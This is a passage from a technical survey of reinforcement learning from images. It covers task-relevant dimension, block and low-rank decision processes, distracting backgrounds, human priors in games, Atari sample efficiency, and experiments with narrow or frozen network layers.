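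### Which variables matter

Clouds drifting behind a game add to the dimension of its images but do not affect the best move. The best move in Pong depends on the ball's velocity, which a single frame does not show. The task-relevant dimension can therefore be lower or higher than the dimension of the images.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines what matters precisely by sorting histories of observations and actions into groups. Two histories may share a group only if every action gives them the same distribution of rewards and the same chance of moving to each group. The coarsest such grouping, a bisimulation, merges all histories that differ only in irrelevant detail, and an agent that knows only the current group can still play optimally. One can then take the task-relevant dimension to be the number of coordinates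 needed to specify a group. For Pong, this is about six, regardless of how many clouds are in the picture.

### Four altered games

Suppose a street camera feeds live video into the black background of Pong. The best move never depends on the video, but if the video raises the dimension of the images from five to ten, the number of examples needed under the local-averaging formula rises from $10^7$ to $10^{12}$. On the full screen, changing the brightness of the whole background by 0.1 adds 336 to the squared distance between two frames, while moving a small ball adds at most 16. The nearest stored frames are therefore those with a similar street scene, wherever the ball is. A learner that ignored the background would need no extra examples.

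Suppose there is no video, but a fixed cipher turns each frame into its own random-looking pattern of black and white before the agent sees it. Any two patterns differ in about half of their 7,056 pixels and lie about 59 apart, whether the ball has moved one pixel or crossed the screen. Shuffling the pixels would not have this effect, because it leaves all distances between frames unchanged (although a convolutional network would learn less well). Under the cipher, the state variables are the same as before and each pattern still identifies its state, but an example no longer gives any information about neighbouring states. The agent would have to see all 6,561 patterns for the white four-pixel square, and 43 million for two squares that move independently.

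A combination lock is difficult because there are so many possible sequences of actions. The agent must make ten correct joystick moves in a row, choosing from 18 at each step, and receives a reward only at the end. The state consists of the step number and a switch that records whether all moves so far were right, so nothing varies continuously. Yet there are $18^{10}$, or about 3.6 trillion, possible sequences, and trying them all at 15 moves a second would take about 75,000 years. If the picture showed the switch, the agent could find the correct move at each step by trying the moves one at a time, and would need at most 180 attempts in total.

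In a game, a deadly bullet might cover two white pixels on a black screen of 84 by 84. Many agents learn a compressed description of each frame by training a network to reconstruct the frame from it. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, leaving out the bullet adds 2 to the squared error, while getting every pixel wrong by 0.02 adds 2.8. A network with limited capacity can therefore reduce its error more by matching the exact shade of the background than by drawing the bullet. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) write in *StarWM* that the training signal grows with pixel area, not with relevance to how the game develops. Even if the images have only a few dimensions, the compressed description can omit the two that give the bullet's position, which the agent needs to survive.

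### Hidden states and decoders

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, named the standard theoretical model of a small state behind a large picture the block Markov decision process. The model has a finite set of hidden states. At each step, the current state produces an image at random, and the state and the agent's action together determine the probability of each next state. A state can produce many different images, but each image can come from only one state. The images therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each state, and a function called the decoder maps each image to its state. Single frames of Pong break the rule that each image comes from only one state, but frame stacks roughly satisfy it.

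The agent never sees the states, so it has no labels to train the decoder on. Du and colleagues solve this by working forward one step at a time. The agent goes to a state it already knows, takes a random action and records the image that follows. It then trains a function to predict from the image which earlier state and action led to it. If the game is deterministic, each pair of state and action leads to only one next state, so two images come from the same state exactly when their predicted pairs match, however different the images look. The agent groups the images by these predictions to get the states for the next step.

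This turns the problem into supervised learning, where the number of possible images drops out. Suppose the agent chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate functions, one of which is correct. A candidate that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the images agrees with $n$ random labelled examples with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The chance that any such candidate survives is at most $|\mathcal{F}|(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is below $\delta$ once

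$$n \ge \frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $2^{128}$ candidates, an error of 1 per cent and a failure probability of 5 per cent, about 9,200 examples are enough. The formula does not include the size of the image space.

For deterministic games, Du and colleagues prove that the agent can find a way to every state in about

$$M^2K^2H\,\log|\mathcal{G}|$$

episodes, where $M$ is the largest number of states at any step, $K$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps and $\mathcal{G}$ the set of candidate functions. For the ten-step lock with two states per step and $2^{128}$ candidates, this is about 1.1 million episodes, ignoring constants and smaller logarithms. Trying every sequence would take 3.6 trillion.

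They tested the method on locks of $H$ steps, with three states per step and four actions, where $2^H$ of the $4^H$ action sequences can earn a reward. Ordinary Q-learning, which explores by making occasional random moves, could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 episodes, even though it was given the hidden states directly. The new method received only noisy observations and did far better. However, those observations were lists of $H+3$ numbers, which are much easier to decode than a game screen.

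### What the guarantees assume

The set of candidate decoders must include a correct one and be small enough that its logarithm is manageable. If the cipher is a known algorithm with a secret 128-bit key, there are $2^{128}$ possible decoders. A few thousand examples contain enough information to identify the right one, but finding it may be computationally infeasible. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also notes that learning in block processes is strictly harder than the matching supervised task.

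If the cipher can be any assignment of patterns to states, the agent lacks even the information it needs to decode the images. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a lock with $H$ steps, each with one good hidden state, one bad one, and $2^{2H}$ possible images. For 20 steps, that is about a trillion images per step, and specifying which image belongs to which state takes nearly as many bits. Any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with $H$. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) uses a similar lock and explains that the agent almost never sees the same image twice, so it cannot tell whether it has returned to a state. Starting episodes from a varied set of situations does not solve this problem. This lock combines the cipher with the combination lock, in that each image reveals whether the agent is on track but the agent has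 no way to learn how to read it.

Exploration requires assumptions too. In games with random transitions, the bound of Du and colleagues grows at least as fast as $1/\mu^3$, where $\mu$ is the best achievable chance of reaching the hardest state. If even the best policy reaches that state only one time in ten, this factor is at least 1,000. The method also requires any two states to differ in how the agent can arrive at them, because it identifies states by their predecessors.

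### Low rank and continuous states

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *FLAMBE*, studied a broader class, low-rank decision processes. Here the probability of the next image $x'$, given the current image $x$ and the action $a$, is a sum of $d$ products:

$$T(x' \mid x, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x,a)\,\mu_i(x').$$

The $d$ functions $\phi_i$ summarise everything about the present that helps predict the next image. A block process is a special case, with $d$ at most the number of hidden states. Some processes in the broader class have $d = 2$ but would need a separate hidden state for every image if written as block processes.

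The rank $d$ differs from the intrinsic dimension. If a player can move the white square to any of its 6,561 positions and each move has a deterministic result, the matrix of transition probabilities has rank 6,561, although the images vary along only two coordinates. Block and low-rank models treat states as separate items and ignore that neighbouring positions behave alike. They explain why the number of images need not matter, but not why two coordinates should be easier to learn than ten.

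Agarwal and colleagues also show that low rank alone cannot remove the dependence on the number of images. The agent again needs limited sets of candidates for $\phi$ and $\mu$ that contain the true functions. Their bound grows as $d^7K^9H^{22}/\varepsilon^{10}$. For ten steps, $H^{22}$ alone is $10^{22}$, so the bound is useless for predicting how long training takes.

Shah and colleagues use "low rank" to describe the value function instead of the transitions. Suppose the states have dimension $d_1$ and the actions have dimension $d_2$. If the value function is a sum of a few terms, each the product of a function of the state and a function of the action, the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ falls from $d_1+d_2+2$ to $\max(d_1,d_2)+2$. Their proof works only when the discount factor is small, which rules out most games.

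*Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Latent Dynamics* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2024) again uses the distance between states. The hidden state is a point in a continuous space, and the agent sees only images of it. The number of episodes needed again depends on the logarithm of the number of decoders and not on the number of images, but it grows exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state and the actions. With four state dimensions and one action dimension, it grows as $\varepsilon^{-13}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-7}$ for an agent that sees the state directly. Nobody knows whether the larger exponent is necessary.

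This result and the theorem of Xu and colleagues need the same strong smoothness condition, which deterministic games violate. If the agent sees the state, it is enough that the optimal value functions change gradually, which is a weaker condition. Song and colleagues prove that this weaker condition is not enough when the agent sees only images. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed then grows exponentially with the length of an episode, even if there are only two actions and a handful of cells can cover the hidden state space at each step. The exception is when there are few decoders or few images.

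### Backgrounds that the agent cannot affect

A street video is harder for this theory to handle than random noise. In a block process, each image can contain fresh noise, but the cars in a video continue from one frame to the next, so they belong to the hidden state. A background with 100 independent on-off switches multiplies the number of states by $2^{100}$.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, therefore split the hidden state into a part $s$ that the agent can influence and a part $\xi$ that changes by itself and never affects $s$. They showed how common methods fail in this setting:

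- Contrastive methods learn to tell real transitions from fake ones. The cars help with this, so the learned description keeps them and treats each arrangement of cars as a new state.
- Inverse dynamics predicts the action from two consecutive images. It ignores the cars, but it can also merge states that the agent needs to tell apart.
- Bisimulation merges all states until the agent finds a reward, so it gives no help in finding the first one.

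Their own method makes the agent follow a fixed sequence of moves $v$, chosen at random from a list, and trains a network to predict from the final image $x$ which sequence it was. The probability of the image is

$$P(x \mid v) = q(x \mid s, \xi)\,P(s \mid v)\,P(\xi),$$

where $q$ is the probability that $s$ and $\xi$ produce this image. Since only the middle factor depends on $v$, the other two cancel when the network compares sequences:

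$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{P(s \mid v)}{\sum_{v'} P(s \mid v')}.$$

The best prediction depends only on $s$, so encoding the video does not improve the network's predictions. The cancellation requires the agent to follow fixed sequences of moves, so that its moves do not depend on the cars. If the controllable part of the game is almost deterministic, the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of controllable states and does not depend on the number of backgrounds.

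Efroni and colleagues tested this on locks with ten actions, between 5 and 40 steps, and irrelevant switches that flipped at random. Their method solved all of them within 500,000 episodes. PPO failed even at five steps, but with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states it solved locks of up to ten steps. HOMER, a contrastive method from *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019), failed at every length, as did inverse dynamics and bisimulation. This is strong evidence that irrelevant variation can be filtered out, though the environment was built to match the theory.

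### Robots in front of moving pictures

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds similar distractions to a standard set of simulated robot tasks. It changes the colours of objects, moves the camera and projects real videos behind the robot, but keeps the physics the same. The distractions change only between episodes in the "static" versions, and also during them in the "dynamic" ones. The scores below are averages over six tasks after 500,000 steps, for two algorithms that both train on randomly cropped images.

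| Distractions | SAC | QT-Opt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 836 | 820 |
| Easy, static | 182 | 317 |
| Easy, dynamic | 270 | 343 |
| Medium, static | 113 | 165 |
| Medium, dynamic | 89 | 103 |

At the last level, the agents barely beat a "blind" agent whose camera pointed away from everything relevant.

Intrinsic dimension does not explain the size of these drops well. A video clip adds at most one coordinate, the position in the clip, and a choice between four clips adds none. With backgrounds as the only distraction, SAC kept 75 per cent of its score when four clips played, but only 41 per cent when each episode showed a single still from them. Both versions use the same set of backgrounds, so their images have the same dimension. Stone and colleagues suggest that moving backgrounds help because the agent sees more backgrounds during training. The number of pixels that change, and how many of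 the possible backgrounds the agent has seen, seem to matter more here than intrinsic dimension.

*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) matches the first thought experiment more closely. It adds moving objects that look like the real target to three control tasks, at nine levels of difficulty, without changing the tasks or the target's motion. Each extra object that moves freely in a plane adds two dimensions to the images and none to the task.

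### Keeping only what matters

Newer methods try to learn the task-relevant variables directly. Most of them build on world models, networks that predict how a situation will develop so that the agent can practise in the predicted situations. DreamerV3, a widely used world model, learns by reconstructing its input images. Zhang and colleagues tested what it retains by showing it films with a shape overlaid on them. The shape's form depended on the agent's actions, while its position changed at random at every step. DreamerV3 encoded the position almost perfectly but lost track of the form when predicting 15 steps ahead. This is direct evidence for the bias behind the bullet example, although the shape was much larger than the bullet's two pixels.

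StarWM instead reconstructs only the parts of the image from which a network can predict the agent's action or recognise the next frame. On six robot tasks with video backgrounds, a version that also predicts reward had the highest overall score of the methods tested, with three runs per method. Reward prediction helps with objects that the agent needs to watch but cannot move, such as a falling rock. A filter that keeps only what the agent controls might discard them. This risk is deliberate in *CF-JEPA* (2026), which learns without rewards and splits its internal description into controllable and uncontrollable parts so that control stays reliable when the uncontrollable part changes.

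*TaskSense* (2026) filters the image before encoding it and outperformed DreamerV3 on every task tested with distracting natural backgrounds. Freed and colleagues drop reconstruction. Their network must predict rewards from its compressed state, and must also predict its next compressed state as accurately as a second network that receives the whole history. If the second network predicts better, the compressed state has lost relevant information. The method achieved the highest average score on the Distracting Control Suite, significantly ahead of earlier methods, without the random cropping that agents relied on in 2021.

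Their theorem does not guarantee that the network discards the background, because a network that keeps everything also passes both tests. A small amount of noise added to the compressed state limits how much it can hold, which pushes the network to discard information. Before the agent has found any reward, a network that gives every situation the same code also passes both tests, which is the weakness that Efroni and colleagues found in bisimulation. Running and walking tasks give rewards throughout, so success on them does not show that the method could open a combination lock.

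### People and a game with new textures

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how changing a game's appearance affected human players. The player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers redrew the game in several ways without changing its rules, layout or shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each main version, and they were told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

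| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with platform-like textures | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platform-like textures, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

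The new textures stay fixed while the game runs, so they add no directions of variation. The state variables are also unchanged, and nearby states still look alike. But players could guess less in advance. In the original, nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. In terms of block processes, people start with a short list of plausible decoders, in which ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous, and the new textures make that list useless. The figure for the hardest version is less certain than the others, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay.

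People might also have slowed down on the redrawn games because the images were harder to make out. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained an agent with a curiosity bonus on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. Masking the meaning of objects, hiding them among decoys or disguising the platforms made no significant difference to the agent. Removing the similarity between platforms roughly doubled the steps it needed, probably because a convolutional network, like a person, responds similarly to things that look alike. The averages cover only successful runs, but they support the view that people slowed down because they could no longer use their prior knowledge.

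That knowledge explains only part of the gap between people and the agent. In another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the original textures and 6,500 with new ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. Even with the new textures, people still knew that things fall and that the left arrow usually moves the character left. When the researchers reversed the arrow keys in the full game, people's average time rose from 1.8 to about 3 minutes.

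Prior knowledge can also mislead. In a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

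## What agents trained on pixels show about sample efficiency

In 2019, a standard agent that learned simulated robot tasks from images scored less than half as much, on average, as the same agent given the state variables. By 2021, researchers had closed this gap on the easier tasks by changing how agents learn, although the images varied in as few directions as before. Researchers have also restricted an agent's network and found that it can still play with few free weights, few neurons or one very narrow layer. How small these can be depends on the task and the network as well as on the images.

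### The same task from state and from images

*DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced a set of simulated robot tasks that an agent can learn either from state variables, such as joint angles and speeds, or from rendered images. The physics, actions and rewards stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the observations. An episode lasts 1,000 simulated steps, and the highest possible score is 1,000. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared soft actor-critic (SAC) on both kinds of input and also listed results for PlaNet, an early world model that learns from images. The image version of SAC received three consecutive colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers.

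| Task | Episodes | SAC, images | PlaNet, images | SAC, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | 1,000 | 645 | 659 | 945 |
| Walker walk | 1,000 | 33 | 949 | 974 |
| Ball in cup | 2,000 | 593 | 861 | 981 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 2,000 | 758 | 802 | 860 |
| Reacher, easy | 2,500 | 121 | 949 | 953 |
| Cheetah run | 3,000 | 366 | 701 | 836 |

The simulator draws the images from the state, so they have few degrees of freedom, yet SAC failed to learn to walk from them. With the same number of episodes, PlaNet learned from images well enough to almost match the agent trained on states, so the images contained the necessary information. Yarats and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to rewards being too scarce to train a large network to extract a compact state from pixels.

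The number of moving parts does not explain which tasks had the largest drop in score when agents learned from images instead of state. The reacher is an arm with two joints and a target, so its images show about four variables, while the Cheetah's show nine. Yet SAC with images reached only 13 per cent of the state agent's score on the reacher, compared with 44 per cent on the Cheetah.

Images can also leave out information that the state variables include, such as the position of a robot's leg when another leg hides it. *V-Simba* (2026) treats control from pixels as partially observed for this reason. Part of a gap in scores between agents trained on pixels and agents trained on state variables may therefore come from missing information rather than the difficulty of reading the image.

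### What closed the gap

Yarats and colleagues added an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each image, so that every frame gives a training signal even without a reward. Training the autoencoder only once, on frames from random play, worked worst. Updating it more often helped, probably because a better agent reaches poses that random play never does, but the agent still performed worse than one given state variables. When they also let the agent's own learning signals adjust the encoder, training became unstable. They traced this to the random noise in their type of autoencoder and the constantly changing signal from the policy. After they removed both causes, the agent matched the best world models of the time on many tasks.

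Image augmentation was a simpler remedy. The agent trains on altered copies of each frame, typically shifted by a few pixels in a random direction, while the value it should predict stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow* (2021) reports that two augmentation methods, DrQ and RAD, had closed the gap on the simpler tasks, which it lists as the six in the table. The tests had also become stricter. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares agents after only 100,000 and 500,000 steps, while the runs in the table lasted one to three million.

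Random shifts add two directions in which the training images vary, so if anything they raise the intrinsic dimension. They speed up learning because the agent learns to ignore these directions when estimating value. The theory of local averaging predicts slower learning with each added dimension, but only for a learner without information about which directions it can ignore.

Augmentation remains useful. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to control an instrument for studying crystals, and augmentation with random shifts clearly improved both algorithms it tested. According to the paper, augmentation helps because it reduces the inconsistent corrections that errors in the predicted values send to different parts of the convolutional network.

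The gap remained on some harder tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow* lists five on which earlier image-based agents learned more slowly than the state agent or never reached its score. One is swinging up a single pendulum, which has only two state variables, angle and speed. This task is hard because the agent gets no reward until the pendulum is near the top.

At the other extreme, agents learning to make a simulated humanoid run from images are usually given 30 million frames, ten times as many as for tasks of medium difficulty. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) left the humanoid out of its image tests for this reason. A humanoid has many more joints than a Cheetah, but it is also harder to balance, so the extra frames do not reflect the effect of dimension alone.

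### Atari in 100,000 steps

For Atari games, researchers usually compare methods after a fixed amount of experience. The most common limit is 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, in each of 26 games. This is just under two hours of play and one twenty-fifth of the frames that the 2013 agents used. To make games comparable, researchers rescale each score:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

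In Pong, random play averages −20.7 points and a professional human player averages 14.6, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). On a scale where random play is 0 and the human player is 1, an agent that wins as many points as it loses scores 0.59.

In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* compared three methods by the average of the middle half of their scores, which reduces the effect of very easy and very hard games. BBF, an earlier method, scored 0.84, and a scaled-up version of it scored 0.72. MeanQ-BBF, which combines BBF with an ensemble, scored 0.96. On this measure, agents now play almost as well as the human reference players after less than two hours of experience.

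Performance varies widely between games. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists a mean human-normalised score of 1.25 for the world model DreamerV3, but a median of 0.49. Boxing alone contributes 0.26 to that mean, because DreamerV3 scored 82 and the human reference is 12.1. In Breakout it scored 10, or 29 per cent of the human level. The intrinsic dimension of the images doesn't explain this difference well, since Boxing has four continuous variables (two coordinates for each fighter) and Breakout has three. The difference may also partly reflect how well the human players played each game.

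In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. An agent that only holds the joystick up scores about 21, but DreamerV3 scored 0. DreamerV3 failed to discover a useful action, and a simpler image would not necessarily have helped.

Agents now need much less experience to learn these games than they did in 2013. The games' images have not changed since then, so the improvement must come from better methods. The early agents needed far more experience than any minimum that the intrinsic dimension may set.

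### Training with few free weights

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many independent directions a network's weights need in order to learn a task. They started from random weights $\theta_0$ and allowed changes only within a random subspace:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pu.$$

Here $P$ is a fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the $m$ numbers in $u$. The value of $m$ was increased until the network reached 90 per cent of the performance of ordinary training.

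The toy example has 1,000 weights in ten groups, and the weights in each group must add up to a given total. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the weights can change without breaking any of them. Training in a random subspace succeeded once the subspace's dimension, $m$, reached ten.

| Problem | Input | Weights | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | state | 562 | 4 |
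| Walking humanoid | state | 166,673 | 700 |
| Pong | images | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional | images | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST digits, fully connected | images | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | images | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | images | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | images | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The MNIST results confirm that this number depends on the network and the labels as well as the images. All three rows use the same digits, but the count ranges from 290 to 190,000. When the pixels in every digit were shuffled in the same way, the fully connected network still needed 750 directions, but the convolutional network needed 1,400 instead of 290.

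Pong required 6,000 directions, about a thousand times the number of variables needed to describe a frame stack. The humanoid has far more moving parts but required fewer directions, probably because its network received the state directly. Many of Pong's directions may therefore be needed for learning to interpret the screen. Training on Pong's state variables would test this, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

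The training algorithm may also affect how many directions are needed. CartPole needed 25 with a deep Q-network, while the inverted pendulum, essentially the same problem in a more realistic simulator, needed four with an evolutionary method. Network size made little difference for fully connected networks on MNIST. The number of weights varied 24-fold, but the number of directions needed varied by a factor of only 1.33.

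Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) turned the method into a mathematical definition in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. Their intrinsic dimension is the smallest $m$ for which a random flat slice of that dimension meets the set of successful weights with probability 1. If that set is flat, the result is the total number of weights minus the dimension of the set, as in the toy example. If the set is bounded, even a high-dimensional slice can miss it, so the strict definition gives the total number of weights. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest accepting approximate solutions, as the 90 per cent threshold already does, or a small chance of missing.

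The figure for Pong gives a rough sample estimate. Storing 6,000 numbers at 32 bits each allows $2^{192{,}000}$ possible networks. If one of them were exactly right, the formula for choosing among a finite set of candidates would give about 13 million labelled examples for an error of 1 per cent. This is over a hundred times the experience allowed in the Atari benchmark, so the estimate is too loose to be a useful forecast.

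### Atari with 6 to 18 neurons

Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2019), in *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, separated reading the screen from choosing an action. Their encoder built a dictionary of image parts during play and described each frame by a list of ones and zeros that recorded which parts were present. The dictionary usually grew to 30 to 50 parts, but passed 100 in games with many small moving objects. A single layer of neurons, one per available move, then chose the action. That layer had about 3,000 connections, while the networks they compared it with had 436,000 or more.

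The tiny networks beat both main comparison methods on three of ten games: Phoenix, Qbert and Fishing Derby. They did much worse on others, scoring 325 in Demon Attack against 3,590 for the best alternative. To save computing time, Cuccu and colleagues stopped each game after 200 moves, or 1,000 frames. This limited the possible score, so the comparison is harder to interpret and cannot show how well such a network would play a full game.

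The range of 6 to 18 is the number of moves available in each game, so it does not measure the dimension of the images or the task. A small network also does not imply efficient learning. Training took between 1.8 and 4.2 million moves, over 100 generations of 18 to 42 networks that each played five times. The experiment is good evidence that a simple rule can choose reasonable actions once another system has described the screen.

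### Passing everything through a narrow layer

Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, restricted the information that passes from the encoder to the rest of the network. The encoder turns each observation into a list $z$ of typically 256 or 512 numbers. A fixed random matrix $B$ reduces this list to $k$ numbers,

$$h = B^\top z,$$

and the parts that compute values and actions receive only $h$. The columns of $B$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so $B^\top B$ is the identity matrix. Unlike the sparse layer that Tiwari and colleagues added to soft actor-critic, this layer sets the number of available dimensions directly.

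Their theorem assumes that the optimal values are a linear function of the encoder's features, given by a matrix of rank $r$. Such a matrix can first reduce the features to $r$ numbers and then compute the values from these. If $k$ is at least $r$, the last encoder layer can arrange its output so that exactly those numbers pass through $B$, and nothing is lost. The second part of the theorem concerns training. If $A$ is the combined map from features to the narrow layer and $\eta$ is the step size, one step of gradient descent on the loss $\mathcal{L}$ gives

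$$A_{t+1} = A_t - \eta\,B^\top B\,\nabla_A \mathcal{L} = A_t - \eta\,\nabla_A \mathcal{L}.$$

The network therefore learns exactly as if it had an ordinary trainable layer of width $k$.

The rank can't exceed the number of values the network outputs. If the network outputs one value for the whole situation, the rank is at most 1, however complicated the images are. A sufficiently powerful encoder could compute that value itself and pass on nothing else. The theorem therefore does not link $k$ to the intrinsic dimension of the observations.

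Todorov and Sabatelli then tested different widths, with ten runs per setting. For each task, the table gives one width that performed worse than the unrestricted network and one that matched it, so the threshold lies between them.

| Task | Input | Too narrow | Wide enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | images | 1 | 2 |
| Battle Zone | images | 4 | 8 |
| Name This Game | images | 8 | 64 |
| Phoenix | images | 8 | 128 |
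| Qbert | images | 8 | 128 |
| Reacher | state | 2 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | state | 4 | 14 |
| Pusher | state | 2 | 16 |
| Humanoid | state | 6 | 18 |

Qbert uses six moves, so if the network outputs one value per move, the rank of the value function is at most six. Yet a width of eight was too narrow, so the measured thresholds are not simply that rank. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a good solution exists but not that training finds it as easily with a layer of width eight as with one of width 512.

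The number of motors may explain the thresholds for the control tasks. A policy normally has to output a separate number for each motor, which is difficult if it receives fewer numbers than there are motors. The Reacher has two motors, the HalfCheetah six, the Pusher seven and the Humanoid 17. A threshold just above the number of motors fits all four rows, although the ranges are wide enough to fit other explanations too.

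Smaller tasks needed even narrower layers. A width of two was enough for CartPole and for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, although each has four state variables. Simplified versions of Atari games typically needed a width of one to three. With a width of three, the internal codes for Acrobot and simplified Freeway still lay close to a two-dimensional surface, and variation in the remaining direction was only weakly related to value. These agents evidently compute the quantities they need before the narrow layer and don't pass the full state through it.

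Todorov and Sabatelli varied the encoder's width on the Humanoid while keeping $k$ at eight. The learning curves were similar, though the widest encoder, with 1,024 units, did slightly worse. A $k$ of eight may be too small for this task, since the threshold in the table is between 6 and 18. If so, the narrow layer could have limited every version's performance and hidden any benefit from a wider encoder.

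The choice of $B$ also affected the results. Training it gave slightly higher scores on the Humanoid when $k$ was small, but could make learning collapse in Phoenix when $k$ was large. A fixed matrix of ordinary random numbers also did poorly on the Humanoid, where the internal signals grew rapidly. The columns of such a matrix are nearly at right angles to each other, but they are about 16 times too long when the encoder has 256 outputs, so their length may have mattered more than their angles.

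Agents with the narrow layer mostly matched normal performance. The main exceptions were modest gains on Reacher and on a set of ten robot-arm tasks. The Atari agents still trained for 50 million steps, so their results show that the features are redundant, but they don't show that a narrow layer reduces the experience an agent needs.

### Frozen random features

Norton tested what happens when an agent cannot learn how to process images. Three convolutional layers turn each frame stack into 3,136 numbers, which pass through two layers of 64 units. Norton froze the convolutional layers at random weights, so training could change only the later layers. A unit in the first 64-unit layer counts as active if its average output is above 0.01.

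The frozen networks had 1 to 11 active units in Pong, 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders. Networks with trainable convolutional layers used at least 52 of the 64 units in all three games. In Pong, a 32-unit layer used 5 units and two 128-unit layers used 5 and 14, so the counts did not grow in proportion to the layer's width.

Norton concludes that the number of active units reflects a game's complexity, because it rises in the same order as Norton's rough counts of the games' variables. But those counts include brick and alien patterns, and without them all three games have only three or four variables. The number of active units may reflect the variety of these patterns rather than the dimension of the images.

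Norton also switched off groups of units. Every Pong agent lost 21 to 0 without its active units, while switching off the inactive ones made little difference. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because inactive units output almost nothing by definition. When only those units remain, the next layer receives a nearly constant input, so the agent can no longer respond to the screen. In Freeway, one agent scored 21.1 without any active units, because holding the joystick up earns about 65 per cent of the best score.

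The agents with the fewest active units were weak players. The five Pong agents with one or two active units all lost on average, by between 1 and 12 points. But an agent with three played very well, winning by an average of 19 points.

Norton reports that agents need one to three units for deterministic Pong and five to eleven when the previous action is randomly repeated, but the detailed results do not support such a clear difference. Five agents trained on deterministic Pong used three to eight units, and the agents that used only one or two had trained with random repeats.

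Some of the figures are also based on only a few runs. The Space Invaders count comes from two agents, both of which used 42 units. The closest comparison within Pong uses three agents selected from about 20 after an early test. They had 5, 7 and 11 active units and average leads of 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7 points.

Another measure reverses the comparison between frozen and trainable networks in Breakout. The participation ratio estimates how many directions share the variation in a layer's outputs. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, it equals

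$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

With random repeats, the ratio averaged 10 to 14 for two groups of frozen networks but was 3.6 for a trainable network, even though it had more than twice as many active units. Without random repeats, the ratio for the same trainable network was 8.9. Neither measure gives a fixed dimension for the game.

Frozen features also made learning much slower. In deterministic Pong, agents with frozen features needed 45 to 125 million steps before they won as many points as they lost, while those with trainable features needed fewer than five million. Agents with fewer active units did not necessarily need less experience. Among the three selected agents, the one with five active units took about 135 million steps to break even, while the one with 11 took about 50 million.

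### Images, tasks and networks

The experiments with images and state variables concern how hard it is to find useful coordinates in the images. The number of free directions in Li and colleagues' work depends on both the task and the network. The width of Todorov and Sabatelli's narrow layer reflects the values and actions that the network must compute. Norton's number of active units depends on what a network can extract from one random set of features. None of these numbers estimates the intrinsic dimension of the images.

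None of these studies estimated the intrinsic dimension before training and used it to predict how many steps an agent would need. The theoretical bound of Xu and colleagues includes the dimension, but it is far too large to predict training times. The best evidence that a higher dimension requires more examples still comes from Pope and colleagues' experiments with generated images, where the network learned from labels and did not have to explore.

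A direct test could use versions of one game with different numbers of moving objects. Researchers would first estimate the dimension of the images, then predict how much more experience the agent needs with each added object. The added objects must not change how hard the best strategy is to find, or the test would again mix the effect of the images' dimension with that of the task's difficulty.

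## Generalising to screens and levels not seen in training

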